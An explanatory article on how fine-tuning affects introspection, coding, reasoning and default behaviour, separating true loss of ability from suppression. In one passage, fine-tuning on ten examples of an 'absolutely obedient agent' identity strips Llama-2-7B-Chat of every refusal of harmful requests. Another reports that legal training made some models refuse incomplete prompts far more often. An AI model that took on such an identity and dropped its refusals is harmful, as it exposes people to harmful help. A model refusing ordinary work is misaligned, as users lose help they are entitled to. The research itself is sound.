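# Whether Fine-Tuning Damages Some Capabilities More Than Others: Introspection Compared with Coding and Reasoning

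## Fine-tuning, capabilities and the meaning of fragility

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a smaller, chosen set of data. Developers use it to turn a general text predictor into an assistant, to make an assistant refuse harmful requests, or to adapt a model to a field such as law. Fine-tuning usually achieves its purpose, but it usually also weakens some of the model's other abilities, leaves others unchanged, and improves a few. Researchers have long measured these changes in factual knowledge, mathematics and coding. They began measuring introspection, a model's accurate reporting of its own internal states, more recently, and do not yet know whether fine-tuning damages it more easily than it damages coding or reasoning.

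### Pretraining and post-training

A language model uses a large set of numbers, called weights, to turn text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Pretraining sets the weights by having the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting model continues text fluently but often needs a carefully written prompt to answer a question. Post-training is all the training that turns this model into an assistant.

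The Allen Institute for AI published the data and intermediate models for every stage of training its Olmo 3 models, which makes it possible to compare the scale of post-training with that of the earlier stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge, then a short stage on long documents. For the version with 32 billion weights, these three stages took about 47 days. Post-training took about nine days, including repeated runs with different settings. It also uses little data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses most of the Olmo 3 recipe, lists 2.1 million example answers and 150,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

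### The training methods, applied to a legal assistant

Suppose a law publisher wants its general assistant model to answer legal questions as its editors would. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) did something close to this with seven open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The data sizes below come from their paper.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which Thede and colleagues call instruction fine-tuning, trains the model on legal questions with finished answers, raising the probability of each token in those answers. Training reduces the loss, which is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, so a token with probability 0.01 adds 4.6 to the loss, while one with probability 0.9 adds only 0.1. The legal set had about 30,000 legal examples and as many general ones, which the researchers mixed in to preserve general abilities.

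Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, one that labellers preferred and one that they rejected. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the update, which makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. The update puts most weight on pairs in which the model still ranks the rejected answer higher. For the legal assistant, Thede and colleagues used about 51,000 legal pairs and 75,000 general ones.

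In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. With human feedback, the score comes from a second model fitted to people's preferences, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. A newer version, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines it, replaces that second model with a fixed rule-based check. For legal work, the check might be whether every case the answer cites exists.

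Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts which numbers training may change, and a developer can combine it with any of the methods above. In *LoRA* (2021), the original weights stay frozen and training adjusts only small matrices added to each layer. A weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 pair of added matrices holds about 131,000, less than 1% as many. The publisher could then keep one general model and a small legal add-on. LoRA can still have side effects. Thede and colleagues found that raising the rank (using larger added matrices) improved legal performance but increased losses elsewhere.

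### Why legal training changes more than legal answers

The weights that help a model write a clause of a lease also help it write a Python function or a sentence in Swahili. Fine-tuning adjusts these weights using only the training examples, so if the examples are all legal text, the loss doesn't measure any harm to the model's Python. The change may still help with other tasks if they use similar computations, or it may harm them.

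One of the legal models that Thede and colleagues trained, a Qwen model with 80 billion weights, changed unevenly. Its score rose by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and by 0.7% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but its performance across languages fell by 16.4%. A publisher who ran only the first two tests would have missed that decline.

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described how small neural networks lost their ability to do one task when trained on another, an effect now called catastrophic forgetting. The word "catastrophic" is often too strong for what happens today. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) examined almost 30 combinations of model and training and found far less forgetting in widely used training pipelines than earlier research on sequential training had suggested. Researchers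 now use "forgetting" for any fall in performance on something the model could do before, whatever the cause.

### KL divergence: how far a model has moved

Researchers often want to know how much fine-tuning has changed a model before they ask which abilities suffered. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the output probabilities of the original model, *p*, and those of the fine-tuned model, *q*:

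KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*y*) ln [*p*(*y*) / *q*(*y*)]

The sum runs over every possible output *y*. Suppose the original assistant begins its reply to a legal question with "Yes" half the time and with "It depends" the other half. Light fine-tuning on lawyers' answers shifts these probabilities to 0.4 and 0.6, giving a divergence of 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6), or about 0.02. Heavier fine-tuning shifts them to 0.1 and 0.9. This shift is four times as large, but the divergence is 25 times as large, at about 0.51. At 0.01 and 0.99 it reaches 1.61, because the measure rises steeply when the new model assigns a very low probability to an output the old one often produced. The order of the two models also matters, so swapping *p* and *q* in the 0.1 and 0.9 case gives 0.37.

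Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, computed the divergence in the order shown above, on prompts from the new task, and compared SFT with reinforcement learning at equal performance on that task. Reinforcement learning produced less divergence and less forgetting of earlier abilities. In a small image-classification experiment, divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of the training method. With language models, the figure was 71%. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a weaker correlation of 0.52 (about 27% of the variation on a straight-line fit) and some cases where greater divergence did not coincide with more forgetting. KL divergence is therefore a reasonable measure of how much training has changed a model overall, but it does not identify which abilities have declined.

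### Capabilities and their fragility

A capability here means how well a model performs over a family of tasks. Coding is one such family, and a benchmark such as HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, is a sample of it. Researchers group tasks into families differently. *CapTrack* classifies GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, as knowledge and skills, while *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) classifies it as mathematical reasoning. A claim that "reasoning fell" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which tests were used.

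The fragility of a capability is how much of it a model loses for a given amount of further training that was not aimed at it:

fragility = (score before − score after) / amount of further training

The amount of fine-tuning could be measured by the number of examples or training steps, or by the KL divergence. Putting different kinds of tests on one scale is a separate problem. Comparing capabilities is easier within a single training run, because every capability has gone through the same training. The denominator is then the same, so only the losses in capability need comparing.

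*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* reports on eight models of different sizes, fine-tuned with LoRA on the same data about human cognition. GSM8K accuracy fell significantly in six of them, by 25 percentage points in the smallest, with 0.6 billion weights, and by 12 points in one with 14 billion. The average on cognitive and language tasks stayed within 2 points of its starting value at every size. Mathematics was the more fragile capability under this training, but the cognitive and language tasks were closest to the training data, which may explain some of their stability. A measure of fragility applies only to a capability in a particular model under particular training. The same mathematics score might hold up well if the new data contained a lot of algebra.

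### Side effects, and losses that the data ask for

The definition leaves out one important kind of loss, because training sometimes lowers a score by teaching exactly what its examples contain.

Fine-tuning a model for one task can weaken its unrelated abilities. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares models fine-tuned for nutrition with the general models they came from. Before the nutrition training, Qwen3-8B followed an instruction to acknowledge non-food queries 99.6% of the time, but afterwards it did so 10.7% of the time. The developers wanted better answers about food, which did not require the model to get worse at following instructions.

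Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests or keep within set limits, can have side effects. Researchers call the loss of abilities under reinforcement learning from human feedback an "alignment tax", and the loss of reasoning performance from safety training a "safety tax". Safety training may affect introspection more directly. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) hypothesizes that refusal behaviour learned in post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states. If so, a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests would also tend to answer "no" when asked whether it notices anything in its own processing.

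*Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) describes a loss that a model learns by correctly imitating its training examples. Some models write out their reasoning in a marked block before they answer. When researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples in which that block was empty, the model largely stopped producing valid reasoning. After training on code with empty blocks, valid reasoning collapsed most clearly on a coding test, and the effect on chemistry and school mathematics was less uniform. Two other ways of training on the same material kept the rate of valid reasoning high in most settings, with equal or better task performance, so the new subject matter alone did not cause the loss.

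This distinction is harder to apply to introspection than to coding. A developer may decide that an assistant should not claim to have an inner life and write training answers that say so. If the model then denies every internal state, including one it could have reported correctly, it is doing what it was trained to do, and the fall in its score is not evidence that introspection is fragile. If the denials spread from training examples about weapons or malware, they are a side effect and do count as evidence of fragility. The test score could be the same in both cases, so they can be told apart only by checking the training data.

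### The question about introspection

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) requires, among other conditions, that a model's description of its internal state be accurate and causally depend on that state. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) gives an example of an introspective question, "What will my first word likely be?" For the legal assistant above, the right answer depends on whether the model leans towards "Yes" or "It depends", not on the law. Fine-tuning can change that leaning, and with it the correct answer. Coding is different because a function that passed its tests before the legal training would still pass them afterwards.

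To find out directly whether fine-tuning damages a model's introspection more than its coding or reasoning, researchers can test all three on the same model before and after one course of fine-tuning. Studies of forgetting have mostly focused on capabilities other than introspection. Thede and colleagues tabulated the capabilities covered by their own study and 13 earlier ones under 14 headings, which range from factual knowledge to the mechanics of citation but do not include introspection.

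## What a falling test score can mean

Suppose the legal assistant solved 80 of 100 programming problems before its legal training and solves 60 afterwards. The drop could be a loss in the strict sense, meaning that no prompt can get the model to write the missing 20 programs. It could also be suppression, in which the model can still write them but no longer does so when given the old prompts. Or only the model's output habits may have changed, so that it declines to answer or writes correct programs in a form the test doesn't accept, such as inside a letter to a client.

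Comparing drops in test scores across capabilities would mislead if the scores fell for different reasons. For instance, the coding score might have fallen because of the answer format, and the introspection score because the model had lost the ability. Harmon and colleagues measure forgetting by counting the questions that a model answered correctly before post-training and incorrectly afterwards. They caution that some of these wrong answers may reflect a failure to elicit knowledge that the model still has.

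### Changed output habits

The simplest check is to read the answers that the grader marked wrong. When Harmon and colleagues did this for models specialised in coding, they found that a simple question about a US president could produce a reply followed by code, which often contained further answers. This made it hard to identify the answer to grade automatically. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt reduced the problem. If examples that teach only the required format restore a score, most of the fall came from the format.

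Other habits, such as reasoning before answering, affect how well a model works. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* is named for the progressive loss, during fine-tuning, of complete, non-empty reasoning that software can separate from the final answer. The study measured how often four models produced such reasoning, their overall accuracy, and their accuracy when they did reason. After training on chemistry answers with empty reasoning blocks, Qwen3-8B produced valid reasoning on 60% of the GSM8K school mathematics problems. Its accuracy was 80% overall and 98% on the problems where it reasoned, which implies about 53% on the rest (0.6 × 98 + 0.4 × 53 = 80).

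These figures suggest that the model reasoned less often rather than less well, but they don't prove it, because the model may have skipped its reasoning mainly on the problems it found hard. Better evidence comes from Llama-R1-8B, which the researchers trained on the same chemistry answers in two formats. The model still reasoned on all the GSM8K problems when each training example included an empty reasoning block, but on only 58% of them when the block was left out. The chemistry was identical, so the format caused the difference. The tests were small, with 256 questions from each benchmark and two training runs per setting.

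A model can also lose a habit without scoring lower. On the chemistry test itself, valid reasoning fell to 0% in Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B while accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%.

### Changing the prompt or starting the answer

If an ability is suppressed, another prompt may bring it back. A model has to infer which task a prompt calls for. In 2024 Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan argued that fine-tuning biases this implicit inference towards the new tasks while leaving the older abilities in place, which would explain why the usual prompt stops working. The legal assistant might draft a clause about deadlines when asked for a function that checks dates.

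Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, considered this hypothesis well supported on synthetic data and small models but lacking direct evidence from large ones. They trained several models on a series of tasks, then tested them again on the earlier ones. One model, asked to judge whether one sentence followed from another, answered "Health and Wellness", a label it had learned from a different task in the series.

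The researchers first gave the models the opening of a correct written explanation and let them continue. Accuracy rose as the opening grew longer. On two tests of sentence inference, Llama2-13B needed the first 40% of the explanation to return steadily to its old level, and the much smaller Qwen2-0.5B needed 80%. But openings longer than 20% began to reveal information about the answer. With 20% openings, the models with 7 and 13 billion weights recovered only part of their lost accuracy.

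Sun and colleagues then took 100 questions per task that a model had answered correctly before the later training and wrongly after it. For each question, a program searched for a meaningless string of tokens to add to the prompt. With these strings, the models answered more than 90% of the questions correctly. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the program searched for strings that would produce either the correct answer or the opening of a correct explanation. A string chosen to produce the correct answer might do so even if the model couldn't work it out. Running the same search on questions that the model had never answered correctly would show how often that happens.

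### Reading information out with a linear probe

A model can hold information that no prompt brings out. Researchers look for it with a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to the model's internal activations. At each layer the model represents a token as a list of numbers, *h*. The probe gives every possible label *k* a score,

score(*k*) = *w*ₖ · *h* + *b*ₖ

and picks the label with the highest. Fitting the probe sets only the numbers *w* and *b* and leaves the model's own weights alone. Since the probe can do no more than add up weighted activations, it has little power to work out a difficult answer itself. If it predicts well on new examples, the information was probably already there.

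A researcher could record the legal assistant's activations as it reads programs with and without a bug, fit a probe on half of them, and test it on the other half. If the probe identified the buggy programs 90% of the time while the assistant's written answers were no better than guessing, the activations would still contain information about bugs that was missing from the answers.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, used probes to compare what a model writes with what it still represents. They trained small models on an invented grammar in which several interchangeable rules could express each symbol, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of the rules. The deleted rules soon fell from about half of all rule uses in the models' output to nearly none. They fitted the probe on sequences containing only the retained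 rules, so it could not have learned the deleted ones during fitting. It still identified the symbols in sequences containing a deleted rule long after the models had stopped writing those rules. The internal representations decayed only after orders of magnitude more training.

A probe can't show whether a model uses the information it contains, so Luo and colleagues also put deleted rules in the text before a prediction. While the representations lasted, the models used that text to predict the next token almost as well as theoretically possible.

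Their experiments with learning rates suggest that suppression and loss are separate processes. The learning rate, η, sets the approximate size of each weight update. If the updates keep pushing a weight in the same direction, it moves about η*t* in *t* steps. If they vary at random, they partly cancel, and the weight moves only about η√*t*. Moving a distance *d* therefore takes about *d*/η steps in the consistent case and (*d*/η)² in the random one. Suppression followed the consistent pattern and the decay of representations followed the random one, so cutting the learning rate to a tenth would delay suppression tenfold and loss a hundredfold.

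The order was the same in a model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned only on English. It largely stopped writing French long before its representations of French began to deteriorate, which happened only after about 100 steps. Returning to French text before that point restored its French immediately, but after that point the model relearned French much less well.

### Relearning speed and savings

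Hermann Ebbinghaus measured his own memory in the 1880s by how much faster he relearned a list than he had first learned it. The same measure works for a model:

savings = 1 − (steps to relearn / steps to learn at first)

If a model first needed 1,000 training steps to reach 80% on a test, and needs 50 to get back to 80% after fine-tuning, the savings are 1 − 50/1,000, or 0.95. If it needs all 1,000 again, the savings are zero, the same as for a model that kept nothing useful. If it needs 1,200, the savings are −0.2, and the model is worse off than one starting from scratch.

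If a fine-tuned model relearns a capability much faster than an untrained model learns it, that is good evidence that the capability was suppressed. Slow relearning is poor evidence of loss, because a suppressed capability can also be slow to relearn. Luo and colleagues retrained one of their grammar models on the full set of rules at different points in its fine-tuning, and compared it with an untrained copy. Soon after suppression, the model relearned the rules at the three higher levels of the grammar faster than the untrained copy learned them. It was slower than the untrained copy on the lowest-level rules, although its representations of them were intact. An untrained model learns those rules in very few steps, but the fine-tuned model first had to undo its strong tendency to avoid them. Relearning was also slower after longer fine-tuning, even when the probe was still almost perfectly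 accurate.

The formula is hard to apply to commercial-scale models. A general assistant learns to code during pretraining, along with everything else, so nobody can count the steps that coding took. Researchers instead measure how much of the drop in score is reversed by a fixed amount of retraining.

### Spurious forgetting

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested whether a model whose factual recall suddenly falls has lost the knowledge. They invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, a university, an employer and three other attributes. A model learned about 100,000 of them in pretraining and then trained on answering questions about them. Next it trained on questions about 20,000 new people. Within the first 150 of this last stage's 62,500 steps, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about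 10%.

To see what the model still knew, Zheng and colleagues briefly retrained copies of it from various points on questions about half of the original people, then tested each copy on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies from the first 150 steps and to 96% for those from the end. One invented person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, so the retraining could not have taught the answers to the test questions. The model still had most of the facts but had stopped giving them when asked. The researchers call this kind of fall in accuracy spurious forgetting.

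Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, recovered old facts without retraining. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on new facts and tracked its recall of older facts that it had answered correctly before. When the new facts were about invented people, recall of the old facts collapsed while the model had still learned almost none of the new ones. Recall recovered as the model learned the new facts, although the old facts never reappeared in training, and then slowly declined. When the new facts were about real products, recall never recovered on its own.

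The researchers suspected that training on the new facts had made the old facts inaccessible by pushing many internal representations in the same direction. To test this, they subtracted the largest single direction from the change in each weight matrix. This restored most of the old facts in the model trained on real products and left only the slow decline in the model trained on invented people. Subtracting a random direction of the same size had no effect. Removing part of a weight change cannot teach a model new facts, so the restored facts must have survived the training. The slow decline was a true loss of individual facts. The experiment covered only one pretrained model, with about a billion weights, and the effect may be weaker in other models.

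### Telling recovery from new learning

Retraining can restore a score by teaching the ability again, and this is harder to rule out in a safety experiment that Zheng and colleagues also report. Llama-2-7B-Chat at first resisted every harmful request in a test set. After training on ten examples that gave it the identity of an absolutely obedient agent, it resisted none. Training on ten refusals of harmful requests then raised the rate to about 99%. The original safety training may have survived, but refusing is a simple behaviour, and ten examples repeated ten times might teach it to a model with no safety training. Training such a model on the same ten refusals would show how much of the recovery was new learning.

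For factual knowledge, researchers can keep the answers out of the retraining material. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) takes models from which developers have tried to erase a concept and retrains them on paragraphs about the concept that don't directly answer the test questions. It treats any recovery as a sign that the erasure only suppressed the information. This control is weaker than the one with invented people, since a capable model might infer some answers from related text.

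Researchers can also examine how the weights move during recovery. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports that erased knowledge can return after fine-tuning on unrelated material. In its experiments, nearly all of the relevant weight change during recovery ran along the line of the original erasure. The later training had mostly reversed the erasure rather than rebuilding the knowledge in a different way.

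Holding back the test questions does not rule out new learning when the test measures a skill, because practice on some programming problems helps with others. The legal publisher could give the same short coding course to its damaged assistant and to a similar model that had never learned to code. If the assistant rose from 60% to 79% and the other model from 0% to 3%, new learning would be an unlikely explanation for most of the assistant's gain. If the other model rose from 0% to 50%, new learning could still explain the assistant's gain. The publisher should also give the course to the assistant as it was before the legal training, in case the course raises an undamaged model's score too.

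### Abilities that only retraining recovers

In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) applied several of these tests to the same models and got conflicting results. Sheikh trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B-Base on worked solutions to mathematics problems. A "drilled" copy saw 579 solutions about eight times each, and a "once-trained" copy saw 4,480 solutions once. After this training, both solved about 95% of a set of held-out competition problems. Sheikh then gave each copy a short, harsh round of training on everyday instructions.

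After that course, neither copy began to reason unprompted, and each solved about a third of the problems or fewer. Sheikh then started their answers for them by opening the block in which they write their reasoning. The once-trained copy returned to 94.7%, so it had lost only the habit of reasoning. The drilled copy reached 59.3%, often because it stopped after a few lines or repeated itself. Adding the word "Wait" whenever it stopped early closed 41% of the remaining gap between the two copies. Under a threshold Sheikh had registered before the experiment, this result counted as evidence of lost competence.

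After retraining both copies, Sheikh dropped the claim that the drilled copy had lost competence. A single update on solutions to new problems raised its score to 84.7%, and five updates, using 160 examples in all, closed 98% of the gap. The once-trained copy barely changed under the same training. To check whether the solutions had simply taught the drilled copy mathematics, Sheikh also retrained it on chat responses that had the format of reasoning but almost no mathematics. Twenty of these updates also closed 98% of the gap. All the training used LoRA, which leaves the original weights frozen, so recovery may take more training after full fine-tuning.

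Sheikh points out that the reasoning is gone in practice for anyone who fine-tunes the drilled model and stops there. A lawyer using the publisher's assistant through a website can reword a question or add an example, but cannot retrain the model or edit its weights, so the lawyer has lost any ability that no ordinary prompt brings back. The publisher needs to know whether a repair would take 160 examples or a new round of pretraining. If fine-tuning suppressed a model's reports about itself but erased some of its programming knowledge, introspection could therefore be more fragile than coding for users and less fragile for developers.

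## How knowledge, reasoning, coding and default behaviour change under further fine-tuning

Two large studies have compared fine-tuning's effects on many capabilities, and their results for mathematics seem at first to conflict. Thede and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on legal data weakened mathematics in several assistants. Harmon and colleagues found that instruction tuning, the stage of post-training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, improved mathematics more than any other subject they tested. Neither team probed its models' activations to check whether an apparently lost ability was still present, so some of the reported losses may be suppressed abilities or changed output habits.

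### The capabilities in CapTrack

CapTrack is a suite of 28 existing benchmarks, some of them modified, in three groups. CAN covers competence, such as factual knowledge, reasoning, coding and performance in different languages. WILL covers default behaviour, including whether a model attempts a request, how much information it offers and how long its answers are. HOW covers execution, such as obeying formatting rules, calling software tools, keeping to earlier instructions in a conversation and citing the right source. CapTrack defines competence as what a model can do with an ideal prompt, but it uses ordinary benchmark prompts to measure it, so a suppressed ability would count as lost competence.

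Thede and colleagues applied the suite to three Qwen 3 models (with 4, 14 and 80 billion weights), two Llama 3 models (8 and 70 billion) and two Gemma 3 models (4 and 12 billion). All seven had already been trained as assistants, and each was then trained on a single pass through the legal or medical data. A language model judged 14 of the 52 metrics. When the researchers used other judges, the measured changes typically differed by about one percentage point, far less than the changes themselves.

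Each result is a percentage change from the original model's score, so a fall of 8.2% takes a score of 80 down to 73.4 and a score of 40 down to 36.7. Any fall of more than 20% is labelled "catastrophic", whether the metric is accuracy or the number of bullet points.

### What supervised fine-tuning on legal data changed

Default behaviour changed most. These are the averages for each model family after supervised fine-tuning on the legal data:

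| Measure | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, mathematics and coding | stable | −4.3% | −11.3% |
| Instruction following | −2.1% | −13.5% | −2.9% |
| Expected information covered | −0.9% | −14.1% | −18.5% |
| Attempts at incomplete tasks | little change | −17.5% | −54.9% |
| Length of answers | −3.4% | −35.8% | −39.3% |
| Use of formatting | −6.9% | −41.3% | −46.5% |

The largest figure in the table, a 54.9% fall for the Gemma models after legal training, comes from an unusual test. The original benchmark gives a model a long passage with a question at the end. Thede and colleagues cut off the last 100 tokens, which removed the question, and measured how often the model tried to respond instead of refusing. If the Gemma models had attempted 80 of 100 such prompts before the legal training, they would attempt about 36 after it.

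It isn't clear that refusing more often makes the models worse. A lawyer who pastes in a contract and forgets to type the question would be annoyed by a refusal, but it would be worse if the assistant made up a question and answered it. The metric counts any attempt to respond, including one like that. The researchers say the increase in refusals may reduce usability but also reflect a more cautious default.

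Shorter answers are just as ambiguous. If the example answers were shorter than the model's earlier ones, the training taught it to be brief, which a law publisher may have wanted. Thede and colleagues note that in many cases a model's competence scores stayed stable even though its default behaviour had changed a great deal.

These results matter for introspection because researchers typically test it by asking a model an odd question about itself and scoring the answer. If fine-tuning makes the model more likely to refuse unclear requests or answer them in a few words, its score could fall even if its access to its own states hasn't changed.

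Among the competence measures, multilingual performance fell most, by as much as 29.4% in the Llama models. The Qwen models also lost a good deal, while Gemma was largely unaffected. Scores on the two commonsense tests used to check unfamiliar topics fell by 6.3% for Llama and 1.9% for Gemma. The models' ability to answer from a supplied text and avoid unsupported claims hardly changed in any family.

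Reasoning fell by 8.2% in the Llama models and was largely stable in Qwen. Most of the decline came from SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines. A model can get these wrong because it doesn't know the subject, even if it reasons well. But the judge, which scored the written reasoning separately from the final answer, also found that steps followed less logically from one another and agreed less often with earlier ones. The Llama models wrote 13.6% fewer steps. Their answers in general had become much shorter, so some of the decline in reasoning may come from learning to write less.

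Execution changed less than default behaviour, with some exceptions. The Llama models became 16.6% worse at following earlier instructions in a conversation, and the Gemma models 10.2% worse. Citation scores fell by 4.6% to 8.2% in all three families. The models still cited sources in the right format, but they cited the wrong source more often, which would presumably matter more to a legal publisher than the loss of bullet points.

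### Preference optimization did less damage

After DPO on legal data, Llama's reasoning score fell by 1.2%, compared with 8.2% after supervised fine-tuning, and answers became at most 6.7% shorter in any model family. The two methods had used different amounts of data and learning rates, so Thede and colleagues ran a second comparison with the same number of examples, share of specialist material, learning rate and batch size. The average change was −2.71% with DPO and −12.66% with supervised fine-tuning.

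The training data could not be matched perfectly, because DPO needs pairs of answers and supervised fine-tuning needs single ones. The averages also cover all three groups of capabilities, so a drop in the use of bullet points counts along with wrong answers. Part of the ten-point gap is therefore probably a difference in style, but the gap in Llama's reasoning scores suggests that style does not explain all of it.

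Across the seven models in the main experiments, average scores on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, rose by 4.3% after DPO and by 2.3% after supervised fine-tuning. This is evidence against the idea that DPO preserved more because it taught the models less law. In medicine, supervised fine-tuning improved all seven models at classifying whether a biomedical passage describes a cause or a mere correlation, but DPO made two of them worse, one by 45%.

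DPO also lowered Llama's score for refusing harmful requests by 7.1% and made the Qwen models 5.3% worse at using tools. A small trial of reinforcement learning, on three of the models and about 41,000 legal examples, produced an average loss of around 4%, close to DPO's. In that trial, the Llama model's larger losses were in following instructions and producing valid output formats.

When Thede and colleagues applied DPO to models after supervised fine-tuning, some of the losses shrank or disappeared. Llama's deficit in instruction following fell from 13.5% to 1.7%, and its coverage of expected information rose from 14.1% below the original model to 4.8% above it. DPO may have restored suppressed abilities, but the models may also have relearned some of what they had lost, because the preference data included general conversation, reasoning and coding.

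### Losses in culture and knowledge, gains in logic and mathematics

Harmon and colleagues did no training of this kind themselves. They took published models and compared each with the model it came from, using 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. Besides the questions that a model lost, they counted those that it gained by answering them correctly only after training, with a correction for lucky guesses. They then sorted the questions into nine categories. The table shows four of these, with the percentage of questions lost followed by the percentage gained:

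| Starting model and further training | Culture | Knowledge | Logic | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B base: instruction tuning | 15.2 / 3.0 | 15.3 / 7.7 | 4.6 / 9.0 | 4.5 / 15.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B base: instruction tuning | 25.3 / 3.9 | 20.6 / 10.8 | 10.9 / 17.0 | 7.3 / 19.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B base: reasoning (DeepSeek-R1 distillation) | 18.8 / 2.5 | 15.3 / 6.8 | 2.3 / 11.7 | 1.8 / 22.1 |
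| Qwen2.5 32B assistant: small reasoning set (LIMO) | 3.7 / 7.5 | 2.0 / 11.1 | 3.0 / 5.8 | 1.3 / 9.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B assistant: code reasoning (Nemotron) | 21.8 / 5.1 | 11.9 / 5.0 | 14.3 / 13.7 | 16.6 / 10.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B base: continued pretraining on code | 10.9 / 10.0 | 6.0 / 5.4 | 9.5 / 9.7 | 7.4 / 3.2 |

In the first three rows, training turned a base model (one that has only been pretrained) into an assistant or a reasoning model. Culture and knowledge showed a net loss, while logic and mathematics showed a net gain. Because of what the categories contain, these results don't support the conclusion that post-training trades factual knowledge for reasoning.

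"Culture" consists of two tasks, one about sports and one about recommending films. "Knowledge" includes two sets of general factual questions, a test of counting objects and a test of understanding short stories. Most of the questions about history, law, religion and politics are in a separate category called liberal arts. Under instruction tuning, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 5.3% and gained 4.6% in liberal arts, and lost 4.4% and gained 9.5% in science and technology. The Llama model gained more than it lost in both categories. The models kept most of the academic knowledge in these tests, and the heavy losses came from a small, mixed set of tasks.

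Harmon and colleagues grouped the tests partly by whether they showed similar patterns of loss and gain. This makes the differences between categories look sharper than if they had chosen the categories before seeing the results.

Base models' performance depends heavily on the prompt, and the researchers think much of the improvement in mathematics came from making existing ability easier to elicit. They gave base models a few solved examples to teach them the answer format, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

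The fourth row reverses the pattern for culture and knowledge. LIMO is the assistant version of Qwen2.5 32B after further training on a small set of reasoning examples, and it gained far more knowledge questions than it lost. The assistant had lost 15.3% of the knowledge questions during instruction tuning, and LIMO gained 11.1% during the further training. If these were largely the same questions, instruction tuning had mostly suppressed the knowledge rather than erased it. The category totals can't show whether they were the same, but the question-by-question records could.

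### The order of losses reverses between studies

Mathematics was among the main losses in the legal models of the Llama and Gemma families and the main gain in the instruction-tuned models. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, most models also became worse at GSM8K after training on data from psychology experiments. That study used only LoRA and one collection of data, and its largest model had 14 billion weights, so it provides little evidence about full fine-tuning of bigger models.

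The damage to instruction following also varies between studies. It barely changed in the Qwen models trained on law, but in the nutrition study described earlier, another Qwen model, with 8 billion weights, almost entirely stopped obeying an instruction about non-food queries. The two tests are very different, since the first averages results over many kinds of constraint and the second covers a single instruction that the new training happened to override.

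Which capabilities suffer most varies even within one study. Under the same training on the same data, performance across languages was the most damaged capability in Llama but one of the least damaged in Gemma. Thede and colleagues also measured how losses in different capabilities correlated across all their models, domains and training methods. The rank correlation was weaker than 0.3 for 67% of the pairs of capabilities, and the median strength was 0.21. A developer who knew that a training run had damaged one capability could therefore predict very little about the damage to another. The few strong correlations were mostly easy to understand, such as the one between shorter answers and less formatting.

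### What the new data reward

The mathematics results are easier to reconcile given what the models were trained to write. In the psychology data, only the participants' choices counted towards the loss. A typical prompt describes a shape, and the model has to predict whether the person pressed R or C. This doesn't reward working through a problem in steps. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, by contrast, contains many worked solutions. Both kinds of training began from base models, but mathematics performance mostly fell after training on the psychology data and rose after training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so the starting point alone can't explain the difference.

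The same contrast appears among models that were already assistants. Training on the small reasoning datasets improved their mathematics. Training on legal examples weakened it in Llama and Gemma, and the Nemotron training on code also weakened it. After the code training, the 7-billion-parameter model got 16.6% of the mathematics questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and got 10.4% right that it had previously missed.

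One exception to this explanation is OpenMath2, a Llama model with 8 billion weights trained on mathematics. It lost 17.1% of the mathematics questions in Harmon and colleagues' tests and gained only 6.9%. A likely reason is the answer format. When the options were numbers, some specialised models gave the number instead of the letter beside it, and the grader marked these answers wrong.

Training on a broader mixture of subjects doesn't guarantee protection against these losses either. Thede and colleagues repeated their training with the same amount of data from Tulu 3, a large general-purpose collection, instead of the legal mixture. Losses in mathematics and reasoning were slightly larger than with the legal data, but the models handled reworded questions better. Instruction following got a little worse and output format a little better. The original legal mixture had also included general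 examples of coding and reasoning, which didn't prevent losses in either. The subject of the examples seems to matter less than details of how their answers look, though the experiment didn't identify which details.

### Whether the starting model was already post-trained

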